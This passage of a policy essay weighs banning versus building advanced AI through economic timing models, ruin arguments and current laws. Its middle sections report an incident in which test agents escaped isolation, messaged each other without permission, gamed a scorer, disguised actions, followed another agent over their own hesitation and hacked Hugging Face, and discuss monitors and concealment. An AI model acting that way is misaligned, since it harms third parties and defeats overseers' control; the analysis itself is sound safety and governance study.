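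Another repair is to require comparable evidence for the harms on each side, as Steel's consistency test does. If only the end of humanity counts as a harm, the test probably favours the ban. AI agents have already broken out of tests, whereas a ban would end humanity only if another disaster were about to do so and this system would have prevented it. If ordinary deaths count too, the test may favour building. People will go on dying of disease, and the evidence that advanced AI would speed up medicine is at least as good as the evidence that it would escape control.

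The regulator could also prefer whichever choice leaves more room for correction. This favors a ban, because a government can lift a ban after a year, while extinction is permanent. The argument is good if the government really can lift the ban, but weaker if the ban would become permanent. Lifting the ban also does nothing for people who died while it was in force.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on Sunstein's book, accepts that his critique has merit but finds his own proposals deficient, partly because they do not solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis. Both halves of that judgement seem right for AI. The repairs stop precaution from contradicting itself, but a regulator who uses them still has to know what would be lost under a ban.

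### Deaths from disease and ageing

The greatest harm from stopping may be the deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If the system is aligned, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a chance x that the system kills everyone at once, building gives more expected years if

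(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to each life, the limit drops to 33%.

Nobody knows whether an aligned system would deliver such medicine, but even with a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of no change, the limit would still be about 77%.

A better objection is to how the model adds up lives. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept this, so a higher average lifespan cannot by itself justify the gamble.

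*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that the average also leaves out how deaths are normally spread over time. At 62 million a year, ordinary deaths would reach 8 billion in about 130 years, but billions of people would still be alive at that point.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts years of well-being and largely ignores what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. That omission is serious because the surgery comparison depends on a patient who can refuse the operation. But Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, and a majority vote either way would still impose the result on the minority.

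Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and, if they think only of themselves, should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Few people have to choose between building now and never building. If safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting makes the eventual gamble better, although some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, people should build once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

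(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after it (about 0.07%), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, people should wait until it reaches about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year they should hold out for about 3%, because each extra year buys so much safety. At 1% a year, they should build at 69%.

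A 3% annual discount rate also weakens the case for risking the near future to gain distant years of life, because those years count for much less. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for two starting levels of risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk, no discounting | 20% risk, 3% discounting | 50% risk, no discounting | 50% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
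| None | Build now | Build now | Build now | Never build |
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

In this model, discounting makes people more cautious. It can have the opposite effect if life after superintelligence would also be much better, because impatient people then want the better life sooner.

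Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full release. This advice depends on researchers being able to keep the system contained while they study it. In the plain case, the regulator has no assurance that they can. If training is itself dangerous, the pause has to come earlier, when researchers have less to study.

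### Growth, longer lives and future generations

Jones also considers accepting a one-time, immediate risk of extinction in exchange for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The largest acceptable risk depends on risk aversion and on whether AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk if death rates stay the same | Acceptable risk if AI halves death rates |
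|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For fairly risk-averse people, lost growth is therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk of extinction, and lost medical progress is a much stronger one. The halved death rate is an assumption, as is Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years.

In Jones's model, greater concern for future generations can justify either more caution or less, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Suppose AI makes people limitlessly rich at once and risk aversion is 2. If AI does not lengthen lives, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

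That result depends on how one counts people. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population doubles, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this. But if births halved to keep the population constant, total welfare would not rise, and the same person would accept no risk.

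Jones compares using AI with not using it, and notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be better than either. Delay matters a great deal for future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but very little if a cure came 30 years later. Many people alive today, however, would die before it arrived.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity's side of this comparison, where the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose AI starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year (an invented figure). On Binder's approach, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Bostrom's model, which counts only existing people, gives 9.4 years for the same AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational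 gamble for humanity, and warns that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### What if waiting never brings assurance?

The "None" row of Bostrom's table is the case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a finite delay is never best. People should take the gamble now if it is worth taking, and never if it is not. Without discounting, the dividing line is the 97% from the simplest model, and with 3% discounting it is about 44%.

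A delay improves safety only if research makes progress in the meantime. If research can never assure safety, a regulator who insists on that assurance is choosing a permanent ban and should defend it as one.

A delay can also make a system safer without making it possible to assure its safety. Researchers might cut the true risk from 20% to 2% and still be unable to show that they had. Because strong precaution uses proof as its only test, it would treat the system as before, even though the improvement would save about 1.4 billion lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

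Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both limits. AI models already in use also carry some risk each month, so a pause in which researchers learn nothing adds to the danger.

Gan also estimates that under the rule that cuts the total risk to 8%, customers would lose about 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If research were more productive, the version with the smallest loss would need only seven and a half months of preparation, and customers would lose about 4%. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

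Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer the charge that it "only buys time" by saying that time is worth a lot to the people who live through it. If the system would kill everyone whenever someone built it, a 30-year delay would add about 240 billion years of human life, assuming the population stayed near 8 billion. Children would grow up, and many older people would live out their natural lives.

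Growiec and Prettner offer a way to value such time. They ask how far off inevitable extinction would have to be for society to accept it in return for growth of 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, the answer is about 196 years. It falls to 42 years if risk aversion is 1, and rises to 613 years if risk aversion stays at 1.5 but the discount rate is 1%. Even a society certain to go extinct would therefore give up a great deal of growth to delay extinction.

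The reply is strongest if catastrophe is likely. Bostrom's model already includes the extra years that existing people would enjoy during a delay, and those years rarely outweigh the centuries the same people might gain from AI. If the risk of catastrophe were 1%, a 30-year delay would mostly postpone the benefits, and people who died in the meantime would never receive them.

### Less careful builders

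All these calculations assume that a ban stops the system from being built. If it stops only the company in the plain case, a less careful rival may build one instead, in which case the ban only briefly delays the danger.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and learns about half as much from its safety work. In the model, the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap after the leader stops, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, and there is less to copy as the gap narrows.

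If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months. On these numbers, the leader can get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by pausing alone. This doesn't hold for a longer pause, because the follower would overtake the leader.

Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. They also assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its system to stop the other. Under this assumption, a two-year joint pause reduces the risk to 7%, but if the follower carries on after the leader has finished, the risk is 79%. Bostrom adds that it is unclear who is ahead among today's developers, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

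A cautious domestic rule can increase global danger. In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk makes the leader's system safer but slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with a very capable system of its own.

The argument from rivals is therefore a strong objection to a long ban by one country, but a weaker reason for a particular company to go ahead. The company has to show that its system would be safer than the rival's, and that building it would prevent the rival's system or make it less harmful. Otherwise the world gets two dangerous systems. Showing that one system is safer than another may be easier than assuring the safety of either, but a company's confidence in its own good intentions is not enough.

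### The power needed to enforce a ban

A longer pause requires an agreement and someone to enforce it. Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. Tight global enforcement would also make a permanent ban more likely, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Loose enforcement would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. A national security exemption could move the work into the military, with less public oversight.

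People who want the ability to halt AI development also take the problem seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that key safety problems may take years or decades to solve and that racing would make it very hard to stop for long enough. But it lists as open research questions how to avoid authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

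The power needed to enforce a ban depends on what inspectors have to find. Under the agreement Gan studies, they would count chips and audit large data centres, which is intrusive for companies but does not require watching ordinary citizens. In his example, a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme in time is enough to deter cheating, because both countries gain so much from the pause, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

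Enforcement becomes harder as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months instead of 12, and inspectors would have to find a secret programme sooner. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Bostrom describes an extreme case where a pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on consumer hardware. Counting chips in data centres would then not be enough, and a government determined to keep the ban would have to inspect people's own computers.

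## Can dangers be fixed as they appear if some cannot be undone?

A government that is unwilling to police a long ban could let AI development continue and deal with dangers as they appear. Max More recommends this approach for technology in general in *The Proactionary Principle*, which calls for "learning by acting" and prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. People try a technology, find its faults through small failures, and fix those faults before using it more widely. Many machines became safe this way. After boilers exploded and aircraft crashed, engineers studied the wreckage and changed the designs.

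Fixing dangers as they appear works only under demanding conditions. Someone has to notice the failure and understand what it means, and enough people have to survive it to make the repair. The failure must also happen early enough for them to change course, and what they learn from a weak system must still be true of a stronger one.

More's own rules partly account for harms that cannot be undone. Under his proportionality component, a regulator should discount a harm according to how feasible it would be for people to adapt to it. Losing a kind of job would count for less because people can adapt to it, while extinction, to which they cannot adapt, would get no discount. But the rule applies only once someone has shown that the harm has a significant probability, so it doesn't help the critics when nobody has shown this.

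### Small chances of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that learning from experience fails for harms they call ruin. A gambler who loses all his money, for instance, cannot keep playing to win it back. They reserve the precautionary principle for ruin that would spread through a whole system, such as human extinction, and leave other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore want severe restrictions on genetically modified crops but consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited.

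Their main point is that small chances of ruin add up. Suppose each new generation of AI systems carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe from which nobody can recover. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 generations is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Over 100 generations it is about 63%. Developers could truthfully describe every one of these steps as 99% safe.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for each generation. If the lessons from each generation halved the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about 2%, however long development continued. If growing capability doubled the risk each time, the total would pass 50% at the sixth generation. Taleb and colleagues write that someone who keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined with probability 1, but that is true only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. Much of the dispute between the two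 principles is therefore about whether learning reduces the risk faster than growing capability increases it.

Small yearly risks also add up under a ban. Binder's invented figure for the extinction risk from dangers other than AI, 0.1% a year, comes to about 18% over 200 years. If advanced AI would remove those dangers, a permanent ban would mean accepting a small chance of ruin every year. Taleb and colleagues argue that the risk of ruin from nature must be practically zero, because life has survived some 3 billion years of natural variation. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't cover recent human inventions such as engineered pathogens.

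They also reject past safety as evidence against ruin, because the first conclusive evidence would arrive too late. This is correct, but it makes a claim of ruin very hard to refute, and someone could use it to stop almost anything. To limit the argument, they ask whether the harm could spread, which they think analysts can judge from how closely things are connected, without knowing exactly what would go wrong. Harm from advanced AI could spread, since people can copy software in minutes and most of the world's computers share a network. But a harm that spreads may still be recoverable, so critics of AI still need to explain how the spread would end in ruin.

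### What is waiting worth?

Economists have a milder argument for restraint, which applies to any irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version of the model, in which someone has to decide whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land for now can still develop it later, after learning more about what each use is worth. This option has a value, even to someone who does not mind risk. An analyst who compares only the average results of developing now and never developing leaves out this option value.

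With the payoffs used earlier for the training run, building an aligned system now is worth 100, building one after a pause is worth 60, and building a misaligned one at either time is worth −1,000. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 5%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 95% × 100 − 5% × 1,000 | 45 |
| Never build | – | 0 |
| Wait, find out, and build only if aligned | 95% × 60 | 57 |
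| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 95% × 60 − 5% × 1,000 | 7 |

If a pause would reveal whether the system is aligned, the regulator should order one, because pausing is then worth 57, which is 12 more than the best choice without a pause. If a pause would reveal nothing, the regulator should let the company build at once. Waiting is still better with imperfect research if the research never classifies an aligned system as misaligned and would catch more than 76% of misaligned ones.

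Fisher argues that, in general, the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point. Option value can therefore justify a temporary halt during which researchers make progress, like the delays in Bostrom's timing model, but not a permanent one.

The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same may be true of AI, since adding option value to the calculation will do little to help a regulator who has no idea how to compare extinction with a delayed cure.

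Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting to learn more should make people more careful in the meantime only if they have certain preferences. In their model, people use a product that may be toxic, and the harm depends on how much they use over two periods. Between the periods, scientists report on how toxic it is.

The expected report affects current use in two opposite ways. Being able to adjust to the news makes people better off on average, which is a reason to worry less now. But their future also depends more on the news, so they have reason to hold back, just as people with uncertain incomes save more. If v is the welfare people get from consumption, their risk aversion is −v″/v′, and their prudence, which measures the motive to save against future risks, is −v‴/v″. When the risk is small, or there are only two possible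 levels of harm, better information justifies more restraint now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

In a standard type of welfare function, this means a relative risk aversion below 1 (Jones varies this parameter, as do Growiec and Prettner). In one simulation with a value of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut current use from 10 units to 4. Use fell below 2 when people also had no way to remove the toxin later. With a value of 2, the prospect of better information increased current use if people could remove the toxin later, and had no consistent effect if they couldn't. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, so economists who share their view cannot assume that expected scientific progress favours caution. In a later book chapter, Gollier and Treich write that the advice to keep more flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis".

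This result covers only the effect of expecting news. Very risk-averse people may want strict limits anyway. The model is also better suited to harms that build up with use, such as the effects of AI spreading through an economy, than to a single training run that might end in catastrophe. The regulator in the plain case is more like the landowner, who faces one large, irreversible decision.

### When people can learn only by building

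Waiting has no option value if the missing knowledge comes only from using the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that regulators should generally want faster adoption in this case, because it reveals harms sooner. A delay would postpone the benefits and teach regulators nothing. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

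*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also assumes that society learns about the risks over time, but concludes that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly.

Gans's argument is persuasive for schools and jobs, where a bad year does limited damage and people can go back to what they did before. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the experiment that revealed the danger could itself be the catastrophe. In an earlier article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments to find harms "when it is still possible to limit their damage", which for advanced AI depends on whether anyone can keep the experiment small.

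Still, people can probably learn some things about controlling AI only by building it, which is why Bostrom would pause only once a very capable system exists. In early 2026, people could only argue about whether a thousand agents that were supposed to work separately would cooperate against their developer's restrictions. By August they knew that this could happen. A ban on such systems would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would also have kept people from finding this out.

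### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, running them as agents inside a system meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the isolation, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research network. No human had directed them to do this.

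Signs had been appearing for two months. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who responded did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. The agents were communicating again by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

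Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the company the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, without payment from OpenAI, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject those answers. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked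 so that they could trick it. OpenAI adds that its scorer did not check how agents had reached their answers, so this effort gained them nothing.

Agents also disguised some of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found these disguises easy to spot and thought the agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive people.

The investigation looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt notes that it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. There is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI's claim that the repairs will work has not been independently checked.

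### A warning in time, or a failed safeguard?

People who favour learning by acting can reasonably call this a success. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The company also traced the behaviour to four habits: cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Of the tasks agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. This suggested a specific fix, and OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

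Some of the remedies already existed. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It called the incident a "warning shot", strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and delayed some of its training.

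Critics can reply that isolation was supposed to make the testing safe, and that OpenAI had tested and validated it. If a regulator had asked in June whether the agents could get out, the company could have sincerely answered that it had checked. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about, so a check for known flaws would have missed them. The finding about monitoring is also less reassuring because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. They might not do so well against something new, and OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

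For the plain case, the critics have the better argument. The incident shows that people can survive and study a failure of this size, but that they may be slow to notice one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The repair in early July is even more worrying. The company found and fixed a fault, as the method requires, but it did not understand the behaviour behind the fault, and the agents soon found another route.

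Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, doubts that the next warning will be as clear. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra points out that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. They left over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. More capable agents trying to avoid human attention could hide their activity much better. Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Even if that timing is wrong, learning from failures becomes harder as systems get better at concealing them.

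Better reporting would help in the meantime by letting each company learn from the others' failures as well as its own. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had also gone rogue. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

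### Can developers proceed in stages?

The usual compromise is staged development, in which a developer makes each system only slightly more capable than the last, studies it, and continues only if it behaves as expected. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while it did smaller runs to check its safeguards and its models' behaviour.

Small steps reduce the total risk only if developers learn enough from each one to make the next safer, or to stop. Otherwise, twenty steps that each have a 1% chance of catastrophe are as dangerous as a single leap with an 18% chance.

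OpenAI's records give some reason to think that dangers can be fixed as they appear. The company later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had both become more common as the training went on. The dangerous behaviour had grown out of milder versions, so someone watching for it could have stopped the run, or at least kept the resulting model out of the cybersecurity tests.

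A system may behave differently once it is capable enough to cause serious harm. An agent that would escape if it could, but is too weak to do so, may behave the same way as an agent that would never try. Developers who watch only what the agents do cannot tell the two apart until one becomes strong enough to succeed. Making systems stronger in small steps does not remove this problem, because the ability to escape still appears for the first time at some step.

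An agent's behaviour can also change with its surroundings. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated because it recognised it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Testing that agent alone might have shown only the hesitation. Developers would have to test large groups of agents as well as single ones, and a large group can do more damage if the test goes wrong.

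A long record without a catastrophe would not show that the risk is low either. By the calculation used earlier for the Challenger launches, 20 safe generations would be compatible with a risk of up to 14% per generation, even if every generation were equally risky.

Developers therefore need a reason to stop that comes well before a disaster. Before each stage, they could write down what they expect the system to do and what they believe it cannot do, then stop if any prediction fails, even harmlessly. Under this rule, OpenAI would have halted the work in late May, when its staff first saw agents reach the internet. The rule would still miss a system that could both escape and hide its escape, because the prediction would seem to have held. Developers would have to stop before building such a system, and nobody knows how many steps away it is.

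The company in the plain case wants permission to train a system far more capable than any before it. A regulator who believes in learning by stages could refuse and invite the company to apply for a much smaller step.

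## Which rule do laws, companies and campaigns follow?

The regulator in the plain case is imaginary, and few real regulators could refuse a training run. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) calls the rules that American developers must satisfy before they build or release a large model "anemic". Campaigners, governments and AI companies have nevertheless written many rules and draft rules. These can be compared by what the default is, who must prove what, and what happens if nobody can prove it. They often omit the last of these, which decides the outcome for AI whose safety nobody can assure.

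### Campaigns for a prohibition

In October 2025, campaigners published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly backs the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

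The default is that nobody may build superintelligence, and those who want to build it must first convince scientists that it is safe. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle. Its standard of proof, scientific consensus, is unusual because someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many can disagree before there is no consensus. Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that they might not reach a consensus even if the evidence of safety were good, and the prohibition would then be permanent.

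The demand for public support does not depend on science, so people could refuse a system that every expert considered safe. This partly addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the world for its consent.

Researchers at MIRI turned a prohibition of this kind into a draft treaty and presented it in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training with less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, though people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that limit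 to train.

However good its evidence, a developer could not get permission to exceed the upper limit and would have to wait for the coalition to raise it. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so the MIRI team would set the limit low. They expect the halt to last until critical alignment problems are solved, which could take decades.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. It would limit clusters outside monitored buildings to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of this size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the chip rule makes the upper limit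 much harder to break in secret than the lower one.

The MIRI team admits that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They also acknowledge that the ban they support would have downsides, including lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian control and the end of America's lead in AI. They accept these downsides because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

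Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This is a good argument against fixing dangers as they appear if the next failure could be irreversible. It describes what followed the Hugging Face break-in less well, because OpenAI did change its practices.

### Laws, promises and audits

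Supporters of precaution can cite the bans in the European Union's AI Act (2024) and the checks it requires before sale, while supporters of the innovation principle can cite its regulatory sandboxes and research exemptions. According to *Balancing risk and social good* (Vági, 2025), the Act began as a product safety law, the European Parliament then pressed for more emphasis on fundamental rights, and later drafts were friendlier to innovation.

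The Act assigns the burden of proof mainly according to how an AI system is used. It bans a short list of practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. For high-risk uses, a provider must pass a conformity assessment before selling the system, much as a drug company must get a medicine approved. Most other uses can go ahead with few conditions.

A provider cannot sell a high-risk system until the system passes the assessment, so the Act follows strong precaution for high-risk uses. But the assessment covers matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and a company could pass it without knowing whether its system would try to escape control. General-purpose models, like the one in the plain case, come under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act sets no level of risk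 at which they must stop training.

Vági reports that human rights organisations find the Act's protections too weak, while businesses find its demands too heavy. Ebers argues that the Act rests on weak evidence and does not weigh risks properly against benefits. Vági adds that the Act gives no criteria for its list of banned practices, so nobody can tell whether a new and equally dangerous practice belongs there.

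US federal policy permits AI development by default. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's bad elements need careful management.

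The administration has instead asked companies for promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

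The accord sets no deadline for the audits. Companies have to produce evidence, but they do not have to persuade anyone before they continue building. If an auditor concluded that nobody can assure a model's safety, the company could keep training it without breaking any of these promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. That would help enforce the audits, but the binding version would also have to specify what follows an inconclusive audit to settle whether a company may keep building a model whose safety cannot be assured.

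An executive order from June 2026 lets the government review powerful models before their public release. A draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the signed version allows 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The shorter period matters little for a flaw that testers can find in a week, but neither period would be enough for a model whose safety nobody can assure.

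California has gone further than the federal government, mostly by requiring disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. This is the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. The law does not require developers to prove that a model is safe, so they can build one even when its safety is in doubt. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from training a model until they had a way to shut it down. Vági notes that the legislature passed the bill but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, partly because of concerns about competitiveness.

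### The rules companies set themselves

OpenAI has written stricter rules for itself than any US law imposes. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

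In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its new model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its safeguards and continued with the model.

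One of the August rules is clearly precautionary. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The rule stops work when staff are in doubt, which is rare among the rules now in use. It still depends on the monitors detecting the problem, and software can do a lot in the hour that may pass before a pause.

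OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and nuclear plants do not have. This leaves unclear whether a document would be enough if it recorded that nobody knows whether the system is safe. If it would, training continues. If the document has to amount to a safety case, training of the most capable systems stops, because nobody can yet write one for them.

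After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rules that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

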